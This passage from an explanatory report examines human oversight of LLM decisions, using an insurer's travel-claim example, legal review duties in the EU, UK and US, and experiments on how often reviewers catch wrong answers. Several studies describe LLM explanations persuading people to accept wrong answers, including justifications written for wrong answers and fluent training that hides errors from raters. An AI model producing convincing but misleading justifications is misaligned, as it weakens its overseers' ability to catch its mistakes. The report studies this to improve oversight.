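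| The 1,000 least confident | 140 | 360 |
| All 10,000 | 350 | 150 |

Choosing cases by confidence corrects four times as many errors as choosing the same number at random. Reviewing the other 9,000 cases would correct another 210 errors, or about 23 per 1,000 reviews, compared with 140 in the first 1,000. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how serious an error is.

Of the 360 remaining errors, 60 are in cases that clerks reviewed without catching the error. The other 300 are in cases that no clerk opened, so even perfect reviewers would miss them. To reduce those 300, the insurer needs a better score or more reviews.

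### Confident errors and random audits

A wrong answer gets a high score when whatever caused the mistake also made the model confident. A model that treats the word "reported" as proof of a police report may give "yes" a probability of 99%, state a confidence of 95 and repeat the answer in every run. Comparing answers across runs catches only mistakes that vary, and Jin and colleagues found that many extraction errors are the same each time. In one of their examples, Gemini entered a document's print time as its date of issue and stated a confidence of 0.943, while their combined score for that field was 0.083.

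High scores may also be the norm. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), LLMs judged whether medical reports contained errors, and nearly all their token probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Such scores show little difference in confidence between one answer and another.

The insurer therefore also has to check some high-scoring cases, which it should pick at random. In the example, 300 of the 9,000 unreviewed decisions are wrong, a rate of 3.3%, so an audit of 300 of these decisions would include about ten errors. Without the audit, the insurer would know about the 140 errors its clerks corrected but could not estimate how many errors they never saw. If the auditors also catch only 70% of errors, they will find about seven and estimate the rate at 2.3%. An audit so needs more careful checking than routine review, for example by two people who work independently.

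Random audits also keep the threshold up to date. The cases that clerks review every day are a poor basis for recalculating it because they are the ones the model was least confident about. Jin and colleagues point out that banks already have to check samples of processed items, including automatically approved ones, and suggest using the results to update the system.

An audit is unlikely to catch any particular error. If the model is confident about the stolen bag, the claim has a 1 in 30 chance of being among the 300 audited. But if the same misreading affects 100 of the 9,000 unreviewed claims, the audit will probably include about three of them, and the insurer can then correct the prompt and look for the others.

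## What the law asks of a human reviewer

A confidence threshold or a random audit decides which claims reach a clerk, but what the clerk must be able to do with them is partly a legal question. The answer is spread over several laws, which make four demands that people often merge into one:

1. Explain the system, meaning how it handles cases in general.
2. Explain the decision, meaning why this case had this outcome.
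3. Give somebody the power to change the decision.
4. Give the affected person a route to contest it.

Meeting one of these requirements doesn't mean meeting the others. For example, a clerk may be able to block a payment without knowing why the system proposed it, and an insurer may fully explain a refusal that nobody has the authority to reverse.

The stolen bag is an awkward test case because the error favoured the traveller, who is unlikely to complain. So suppose the LLM reads the same letter but enters "no" for the police report instead of "yes". The right entry is still "unknown", but the insurer's rule now rejects the claim. Suppose also that the traveller did go to the police but left this out of the letter.

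### Article 14 of the AI Act, and when it applies

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 covers human oversight of those systems. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
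- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools are available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

This duty falls mainly on the company that supplies the system, which must design it so that reviewers can do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". The article requires less than summaries of it sometimes suggest. Reviewers must be aware of automation bias, but they are not required to resist it successfully. They must be able to interpret an output, but they need not know why the model produced it. The article sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm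 a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

There is also no settled way to tell whether a reviewer meets the standard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open problem to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough.

In December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone. Most of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier, as the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

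| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices and AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency rules in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Even after December 2027, many systems will be outside Article 14. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the high-risk uses in Annex III, including assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. For insurance, the list covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, so a system that settles travel claims appears to fall outside it. Private companies that put a high-risk system into service before the deadline are exempt until they significantly change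 its design. Osborne Clarke's article leaves unclear whether replacing an LLM counts as such a change, which matters to organisations whose provider retires models every year or two.

The Act also gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

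It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A company could reasonably argue that Article 86 covers nothing until then.

### The GDPR and the phone contract

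European claimants can already use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether an LLM or a decision tree made the decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

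An insurer that refuses theft claims automatically would probably rely on the contract exception, although one can dispute whether automation is necessary. Adding a clerk might not take the decision outside Article 22. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. That case concerned a company that sells scores, not a clerk inside the company that makes the decision, but a clerk who approves whatever the form says relies on it at least as strongly.

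The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment deals with what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false. The information suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

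The Austrian court's expert thought CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information. The CJEU instead held that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because people could not use it to understand and contest the decision. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator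 or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

This standard suits small decision trees. A program can list every minimal change that would reverse a tree's answer, and a shortened path gives a concise reason. The standard suits large trees less well, since a path with 48 conditions is itself a detailed description of every step. For an LLM, the "actually applied" requirement is hard to meet. A record of the model's calculations would be useless to a claimant, and the reasons the model writes may not be the ones that produced its decision. An insurer that copied those reasons into a refusal letter could, like Dun & Bradstreet, give a readable explanation that doesn't match what the system did.

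Article 86 may add little to the GDPR, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it remains secondary to the GDPR. But Article 86 doesn't require a decision to be solely automated. If a bank employee genuinely weighs an AI credit score before refusing a loan, Article 86 could apply even though the GDPR's Article 22 may not.

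### Meaningful involvement in the UK

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which rewrote the British version of Article 22, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone. The Act generally permits significant automated decisions, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

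The Act doesn't spell out what makes involvement meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, addressed this in its earlier guidance on AI, which it placed under review when the Act passed. Under that guidance, reviewers have to weigh a recommendation actively rather than apply it routinely, look at all the available input data, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. For the insurer, the input data requirement is probably the most important. A clerk who sees only the completed form, and not the letter, would not meet it.

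Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar view on 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its report: "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that they also need permission to act on that view, and enough time. This is a sensible addition, because a clerk with 30 seconds per claim may never use their formal powers.

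The committee's views are not law. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, says the committee made 20 recommendations and the government had two months to respond. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also criticises large developers' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify risks. An insurer that rents an LLM can train its clerks and rewrite its prompt, but it can't inspect how the model was built.

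### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the US

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific reasons in a statement. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post by the US law firm Debevoise, gives the example of a refused mortgage. The lender's letter might cite a low credit score, high debt relative to income and insufficient collateral, and add that two delinquent accounts had lowered the score. The lender doesn't have to list every factor it considered or say how much each one counted.

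The duty is in the statute itself, so regulators can change their guidance on it but only Congress can repeal it. It doesn't cover insurance claims or require a human reviewer, and it is the same whether a person, a decision tree or an LLM refused the loan. It is therefore narrower than the European rules, but in one respect harder to satisfy with an LLM. A lender can appoint a reviewer without knowing why its model refused someone, but it can't state the specific reasons without finding them out. The credit experiments by AlMarri and colleagues suggest that asking the model is a poor way to find them.

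The table compares what the EU and US provisions require.

| Provision | Explain the system | Explain the decision | Power to change it | Route to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, to the reviewer | Only help in interpreting the output | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Its role in the decision | Main elements | No | No |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through human intervention | Yes |
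| US credit law | No | Specific reasons | No | No |

### The refused bag

A tree has the clearest advantage when the insurer has to explain the system. The insurer can print the seven-path tree on one page, which shows how it treats every possible form. For the LLM, the insurer can describe the procedure by disclosing the model, the prompt, the fields on the form and the error rate in tests. Knowing that the model tends to misread certain phrases also helps a reviewer. But the insurer can't state the rule by which the model turns letters into entries.

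The refusal is fairly easy to explain because the final decision came from a rule. The insurer can write: "We refused your claim because we have no record of a police report. Your letter mentions only a report to the hotel." This is an accurate account of how the rule was applied, and the traveller can see exactly what to dispute. The insurer can also prove from the tree that a police report would have led to payment. The letter doesn't explain why the LLM entered "no" instead of "unknown", which the traveller hardly needs to know, but the insurer's engineers do if they want to prevent the next such refusal.

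This works only because the LLM's task was limited to filling in the form. If the LLM had read the letter and refused the claim in a single step, the insurer would have no recorded condition to cite. It could still rerun the model on edited letters and report, for example, that adding "I went to the police" changed the outcome in 28 of 30 runs. That would be evidence about the procedure actually applied, but not proof.

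Clerks' power to change the decision depends on whether their software lets them change "no" to "unknown" and rerun the rule, and on whether they have the letter. The choice between a tree and an LLM makes little difference to this. But future decisions are easier to change with a tree, because the insurer can work out the effects of an edit in advance, whereas it has to test an edited prompt again.

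A route to contest the refusal can also work equally well with a decision tree or an LLM. With the tree, the traveller sends in the police report, a clerk enters "yes", and the claim is paid. With either system, the traveller has to know the reason for the refusal and whom to write to. Someone other than the LLM also has to consider the reply, because running the same model on the same letter again would probably produce the same "no". In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Alex Sobel, who chairs the UK committee, emphasises an earlier step, that people should know when AI is used in decisions that affect them.

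Rights to contest do not help catch the original error, in which the insurer paid a claim it should have referred, because no traveller will challenge that payment. An organisation that relied on complaints would learn mostly about mistakes that hurt its customers, so it would still need random audits to find the rest.

### Are human decisions any easier to explain?

Debevoise argues that people who reject LLMs as "black boxes" make two assumptions, that nobody knows how an LLM reaches a decision and that everybody knows how a person does. To show that both are too simple, the firm distinguishes five kinds of explainability:

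- Process: what steps led to the result, and which of them people carried out.
- Design: what the model is for and how it was trained.
- Data: what information went into the decision.
- Rationale: which factors mattered most.
- Model: how exactly the inner workings combined all the factors.

LLMs lack model explainability, but the law firm Debevoise points out that people lack it too. A loan officer can't say exactly how much a general view of the economy influenced a refusal. Lawyers who interview the same student for a job may give different reasons for the same offer. People accept such decisions if they know the process, the data and the main reasons, and that is all US credit law requires. Debevoise concludes that for most decisions, LLMs can already meet the standard that applies to people.

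Much of this is right. Insurers have never had to explain every thought of their clerks, so it would be strange to demand that they explain every weight in a neural network. An insurer can document the process, design and much of the data for an LLM, sometimes better than for a person. A clerk may not remember which page of a file they skipped, but the insurer can store the exact letter, prompt and model version behind each of the LLM's entries.

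The argument is weakest on the reasons for a decision, which matter most to a refused claimant. Debevoise says that an LLM's answer when asked why it produced an output "almost certainly won't be accurate". Yet in its main example, the firm supposes that an AI tool scoring job applications could name the two factors that weighed most heavily. Whether an LLM can do that reliably is the point in dispute. Rerunning the model on edited inputs would help identify those factors, but the firm's post doesn't discuss it.

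One reply to Debevoise is that people can be questioned and held responsible. If a clerk refuses the claim for the bag, a manager can ask whether the clerk considered that the hotel might have called the police. The clerk may give a poor or self-serving answer, but can also admit a mistake, remember the conversation next time, and face consequences for carelessness. Asking an LLM for its reasons produces more text, whose value is uncertain.

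An LLM is easier to test than a clerk in one way, though. The insurer can run it on 30 versions of the letter without the earlier versions affecting later answers, whereas a clerk might remember them and guess the purpose of the test. The GDPR's legal duties fall on the organisation whether it uses a clerk or an LLM, but the danger is that nobody inside the organisation feels responsible. Crick cites the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who require that a system's behaviour be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences. A clerk who approves hundreds of forms a day without seeing the letters doesn't fit that description well, and neither does a developer whose contract excludes liability.

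The other reply concerns scale, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights warns that any harm AI systems cause may happen very quickly and affect a huge number of people. Suppose that 200 of the insurer's claims mention a report to a hotel, and 20 clerks handle ten each. If one clerk wrongly treats these as claims without a police report, the insurer wrongly refuses ten travellers. If an LLM reads all the letters and makes the same mistake, the insurer wrongly refuses up to 200. Different clerks would also answer similar letters differently, which might lead someone to notice the problem.

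This reply is strong, but it applies to trees as well, because a badly written rule also repeats its error in every case. Clerks who attended the same training may share a mistake too. Uniform errors are also easier to correct once somebody finds them, because the insurer can change one prompt and run all 200 letters again. The difference is that an LLM's errors are harder to find beforehand. A claims expert can read a bad rule and object to it before the insurer decides any claims, but nobody can spot an LLM's misreading until someone compares its entries with the letters.

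The human standard is therefore reasonable for the explanation owed to a single claimant, provided the insurer establishes the main reason by some means other than asking the model. It is too low for deciding whether to let one model read every letter. An insurer can tolerate a clerk whose habits it has never measured because that clerk handles a small share of the claims and colleagues handle the rest. If one model handles all of them, the insurer needs measured error rates and reviewers who compare the form with the letter.

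## How often reviewers catch wrong decisions, and what helps them

A clerk who compares the form with the letter may notice that the traveller never mentioned the police, or may approve the payment anyway. When reviewers are shown wrong decisions, the share they recognise as wrong is called the catch rate. In experiments it has ranged from about 20% to about 80%, depending on what the reviewers could see, how easily they could check it and how experienced they were.

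Overreliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a wrong answer because the system gave it. A low catch rate doesn't prove overreliance, since a clerk who thinks a report to a hotel is good enough would enter "yes" even without an LLM. To measure overreliance, researchers have to compare people who see the wrong answer with similar people who don't.

### Checking extracted fields

The experiment closest to the insurer's situation comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had an LLM extract five facts, such as the study's location, the threats to the animal and the main finding, from each of three news articles about threatened animals. All 15 answers were right, so the researchers had the LLM write plausible wrong answers as well, for example "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland. They then asked 162 members of the US public to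 mark each answer as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

One group of 54 people could open the full article. Another 54 saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as closest to the field and its answer. The remaining 54 saw only an LLM's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
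| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Irons and colleagues report the first three rows. The last two follow from them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Accuracy and acceptance both count the right answers that people accepted, so these cancel out when one subtracts acceptance from accuracy:

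catch rate = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups made different mistakes. If 30 of 100 answers were wrong, people with LLM explanations would miss about 18 of the errors, and people with passages would miss about 6. The passage readers would also reject about 11 right answers, compared with 1 for the explanation readers. An insurer should prefer the passage readers' mistakes, because checking a right answer again is less harmful than making a wrong payment.

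Overall accuracy becomes more misleading as errors get rarer. If 3% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would be right about 96% of the time, the full-article group about 90%, and someone who approved every answer without reading it 97%.

The people with explanations were unaware that they were missing more. All three groups were about equally confident, and the explanation group trusted the AI more, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.1 for people with the article. With a catch rate of 41% instead of the 70% assumed earlier, the insurer's clerks would leave about 420 of its 500 errors uncorrected, up from 360.

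The 41% is probably too low for an LLM that actually checks answers. The researchers told the explaining LLM to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected anyway. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. This is an unfair test of a model that checks answers, but a reasonable test of a "reasons" box, where an LLM justifies an entry already on the form.

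The type of support mattered mostly for lists and summaries. The three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as the location. The police-report field is short but takes some judgment to fill in, so it is hard to say which kind of answer it resembles. The invented errors were also rather crude. A clerk who looks for Alberta in an article about Scotland will find no mention of it. The traveller's letter does mention a report, but one made to the wrong people, so that error is probably harder to catch.

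### Explanations that a reader can check

On a different task, LLM explanations helped people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic problems from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six right and four wrong, and each of the four groups of 20 saw something different alongside the answers.

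| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The middle column is a stricter measure than a catch rate, because participants had to reject the AI's answer and also choose the right one. LLM explanations raised this figure by 20 percentage points and did better than explanations written by experts. Participants who saw LLM explanations were also the only group more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time.

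*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely make people and AI together better than either alone, because they rarely let the reader verify the answer. This explains much of the difference between the two experiments. A logic problem contains everything needed to verify the answer, so a reader told that option B contradicts the second premise can check that premise. The CSIRO participants who saw an explanation had no article to compare it with, so they could judge only whether it sounded right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more readily to an AI's output when it is harder to confirm independently.

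The thesis fits another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments less well. In it, 80 people worked with an AI on visual puzzles, trying to find the missing panel of a pattern. They could see the whole puzzle, yet those given LLM explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those shown probabilities. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups got their answers from different AI models, so it may mean little. But checking a paragraph about shapes against a picture is laborious, and even a checkable explanation is of little use if few people will make the effort to check it.

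Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately chose readers who couldn't check. High-school graduates judged an LLM's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25, and the published figures imply these catch rates:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
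|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 64.5% | 45% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 58.5% | 48% |
| An argument for the answer | 66.0% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 53% |

Tossing a coin would catch 50% of wrong answers. The results don't firmly establish Palod and colleagues' conclusion that giving both sides was the only format that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the model's full reasoning were as accurate overall (60.4%) as those given both sides. Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the six-point gap between "nothing" and "for and against" could easily be chance.

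Giving the reader an argument against the answer is still a good idea, because it gives them something specific to look for. In the stolen bag example, a clerk who read "the letter names only the hotel" would know which sentence to check, while a one-sided argument such as "the claimant reported the theft promptly" wouldn't help them find it.

### A score for explanations that expose errors

Zhu and colleagues propose a way to measure whether a model's explanations help people spot its mistakes. A rater judges whether an answer is right, once from the answer alone and once with the explanation. The answers then fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer is right or wrong and whether the rater judged it correctly without the explanation. In each group, v is the share of answers that the rater judges correctly with the explanation. The score, v_bal, is the plain average:

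v_bal = ¼ × (v for right answers judged correctly before + v for right answers misjudged before + v for wrong answers judged correctly before + v for wrong answers misjudged before)

Suppose a model writes so persuasively that raters accept every answer. They judge every right answer correctly and every wrong one incorrectly, so v_bal is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, the same as for guessing. If the model was right 90% of the time, the same raters would score 90% on ordinary accuracy.

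For the CSIRO experiment, a simpler version of this balancing is to average the share of wrong answers caught and the share of right answers accepted, which gives about 82% for the full article, 82% for the passages and 69% for the explanations. Compared with the full article, the passages saved time without making people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but people rejected more of both.

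Zhu and colleagues computed v_bal for seven models on five sets of mathematical and factual questions. The more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mostly because they scored lower on wrong answers. In two small models that the researchers followed through training, accuracy rose a great deal but v_bal hardly changed. Training one of them, Tulu 3.1-8B, on preferences between pairs of answers lowered its score from 0.717 to 0.602 on wrong school mathematics answers that raters had previously misjudged. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such training makes every explanation more fluent and so removes the clumsy passages that might have alerted a reader.

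This is plausible, and worrying for anyone who hopes that better models will make review easier. A less worrying explanation is that an accurate model's remaining mistakes tend to fall on the hardest questions, where they would be difficult to spot however the model wrote. Grouping answers by whether raters misjudged them beforehand only partly corrects for this. The scores for accurate models also rest on few errors. Each set had 200 questions, so if a model got 95% right, half of its score would depend on ten answers.

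The raters were three small LLMs. In a check with 19 students and 40 mathematics problems, the LLMs' ratings agreed moderately with the students' (kappa of about 0.5). The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them, so the explanations did not help people who could already do the mathematics.

Zhu and colleagues then tried to improve the explanations. Rewriting them in simpler language or as numbered steps had no consistent effect. Adding expressions of doubt where the model was least confident didn't consistently help either, because the models' confidence was often a poor indicator of whether they were right. Adding information worked better. For mathematics, another model compared the explanation with alternative answers and pointed out inconsistencies, which raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim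 and marked the doubtful ones, which raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09.

An insurer that uses the checks described earlier already has this kind of information. A search that doesn't find the word "police", an objection from a second model, or a split of 18 to 12 between repeated runs would each be more useful to a clerk than a better-written justification.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which suggests that experience helps professionals catch errors but doesn't stop them from being misled. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which established the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

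When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among those with moderate experience, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

Qazi and colleagues tested advice from a real LLM in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Half of them got error-free suggestions, and the other half got some suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. The group with error-free suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. According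 to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which had presumably made them more aware of automation bias than most. The AI Act's requirement that reviewers remain aware of this bias therefore looks rather weak.

Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so the gap reflects both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a study of 223 health professionals that separates the two. Correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, and wrong support lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. So at least some of the harm is overreliance, in the sense that people did worse than they would have done alone.

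Neither trial included a group that got the same bad advice from a person, so the trials don't show that doctors are especially gullible towards machines. A wrong note from a senior colleague or a wrong line in a textbook might mislead them just as much. The insurer's best remedy depends on why its clerks miss errors. If people trust AI too much, the insurer can warn its clerks about LLMs. If any "yes" already entered on a form looks settled, whoever entered it, a warning about LLMs will do little, and the insurer would do better to leave the field blank until the clerk has read the letter.

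*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the format of an LLM's advice affects how often radiologists are right. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, 7.2 points more often than those who saw a bare diagnosis, and 9.7 points more often than those who saw the list.

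When GPT-4's diagnosis and any explanation it gave were wrong, radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the LLM's errors. The overall benefit of step-by-step reasoning must have come largely from other effects. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't, and the reasoning may have persuaded radiologists to accept more of its right answers. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the benefit was no longer significant.

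Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, following its top diagnosis in 80.0% of the cases where both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. These percentages rest on only four to seven wrong cases per format, so a single difficult scan could have shifted them considerably. Still, it is odd that showing alternatives would make people less critical, since arguments for and against seemed to make Palod and colleagues' participants slightly more critical. The list may have had this effect because it gave arguments for every diagnosis and none against, and its order indicated which one to prefer.

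### Tired reviewers and lost practice

The CSIRO experiment took 17 minutes on average, while a clerk may check forms for years. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They write about AI agents, which carry out many steps and keep asking a user for approval, but most of the argument also applies to checking forms. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop reading them closely. Reviewers also get less practice at the underlying task. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are for the rare occasions when they have to step in.

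Some evidence supports both effects. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research showing that people get worse over time at monitoring a system that rarely fails. Medical Economics reports that doctors who used AI during colonoscopies became less proficient themselves. Much of the evidence about LLMs that Mitchell and colleagues cite is self-reported. Nobody seems to have followed claims clerks for a year to measure how much their catch rate falls.

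The biggest difference between the experiments and office work is probably how often errors occur. Participants in the CSIRO study saw a wrong answer in about one field in three, and some other studies had even more errors. If only 3% of the insurer's decisions are wrong, a clerk sees one error in about 33 claims and has good reason to expect the next decision to be right. This is likely to make the measured catch rates too high for routine work. But paid volunteers from the public care less about the result than people whose job depends on it, which may bias the rates in the other direction.

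Reviewers also catch fewer wrong decisions when a manager sets a target they can only meet by skimming, regardless of how the screen is designed. At the speeds in the CSIRO experiment, a clerk who checks three fields per claim could handle about 180 claims in seven hours with the full text, or about 330 with LLM explanations. The real numbers would be higher because travel claims are shorter than the news articles used in the experiment.

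Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and an end to targets that reward speed over scrutiny, but they did not test any of these. Their most useful proposal for the insurer is to plant known errors among the cases, because this measures the catch rate directly. If a clerk catches 21 of 30 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, plus or minus about 16 points. That is too imprecise for ranking clerks, but the average for ten clerks with 30 planted errors each would have a margin of about five points.

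Planted errors have to resemble the real ones, because a clerk who notices every bag worth 64,000 euros may still miss every report to a hotel. The insurer could reuse old letters whose errors it found in random audits, with the names changed. It also has to make sure that no planted error leads to a real payment or refusal.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is also surveillance of employees, and people adapt to what their employer measures. If the insurer tracks how long each review takes, some clerks will leave the screen open while they do something else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists two measures that are harder to evade: reviewers must give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the system, and somebody later checks a sample of the agreements. Most software requires a reason only when a clerk overrides it, which makes agreeing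 easier.

### Letting the person decide first

If the trouble begins when a reviewer sees the LLM's answer, the insurer can hide that answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The reviewer's first answer also shows whether they misread the letter or read it correctly and then switched to the LLM's answer.

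The evidence is mixed for measures that force people to think before they see or accept an AI's answer. Zhu and colleagues cite studies in which these measures reduced overreliance without making reliance more appropriate. People who simply become more suspicious reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Mitchell and colleagues add that users may like systems with these measures less.

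Answering first can also make people stubborn. In a small study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change it again. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, far less than if they had simply copied it. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was then 48.8%. The surer people had been of their first answer, the less likely they were to change it. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so we can't tell whether answering first helped or hurt.

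The insurer can avoid the problem of stubbornness by having a different clerk settle the disagreement. The first clerk and the LLM separately read the letter and fill in the field, and a program sends any mismatch to a second clerk. The first clerk doesn't see the LLM's answer while reading, so they don't have to resist its suggestion.

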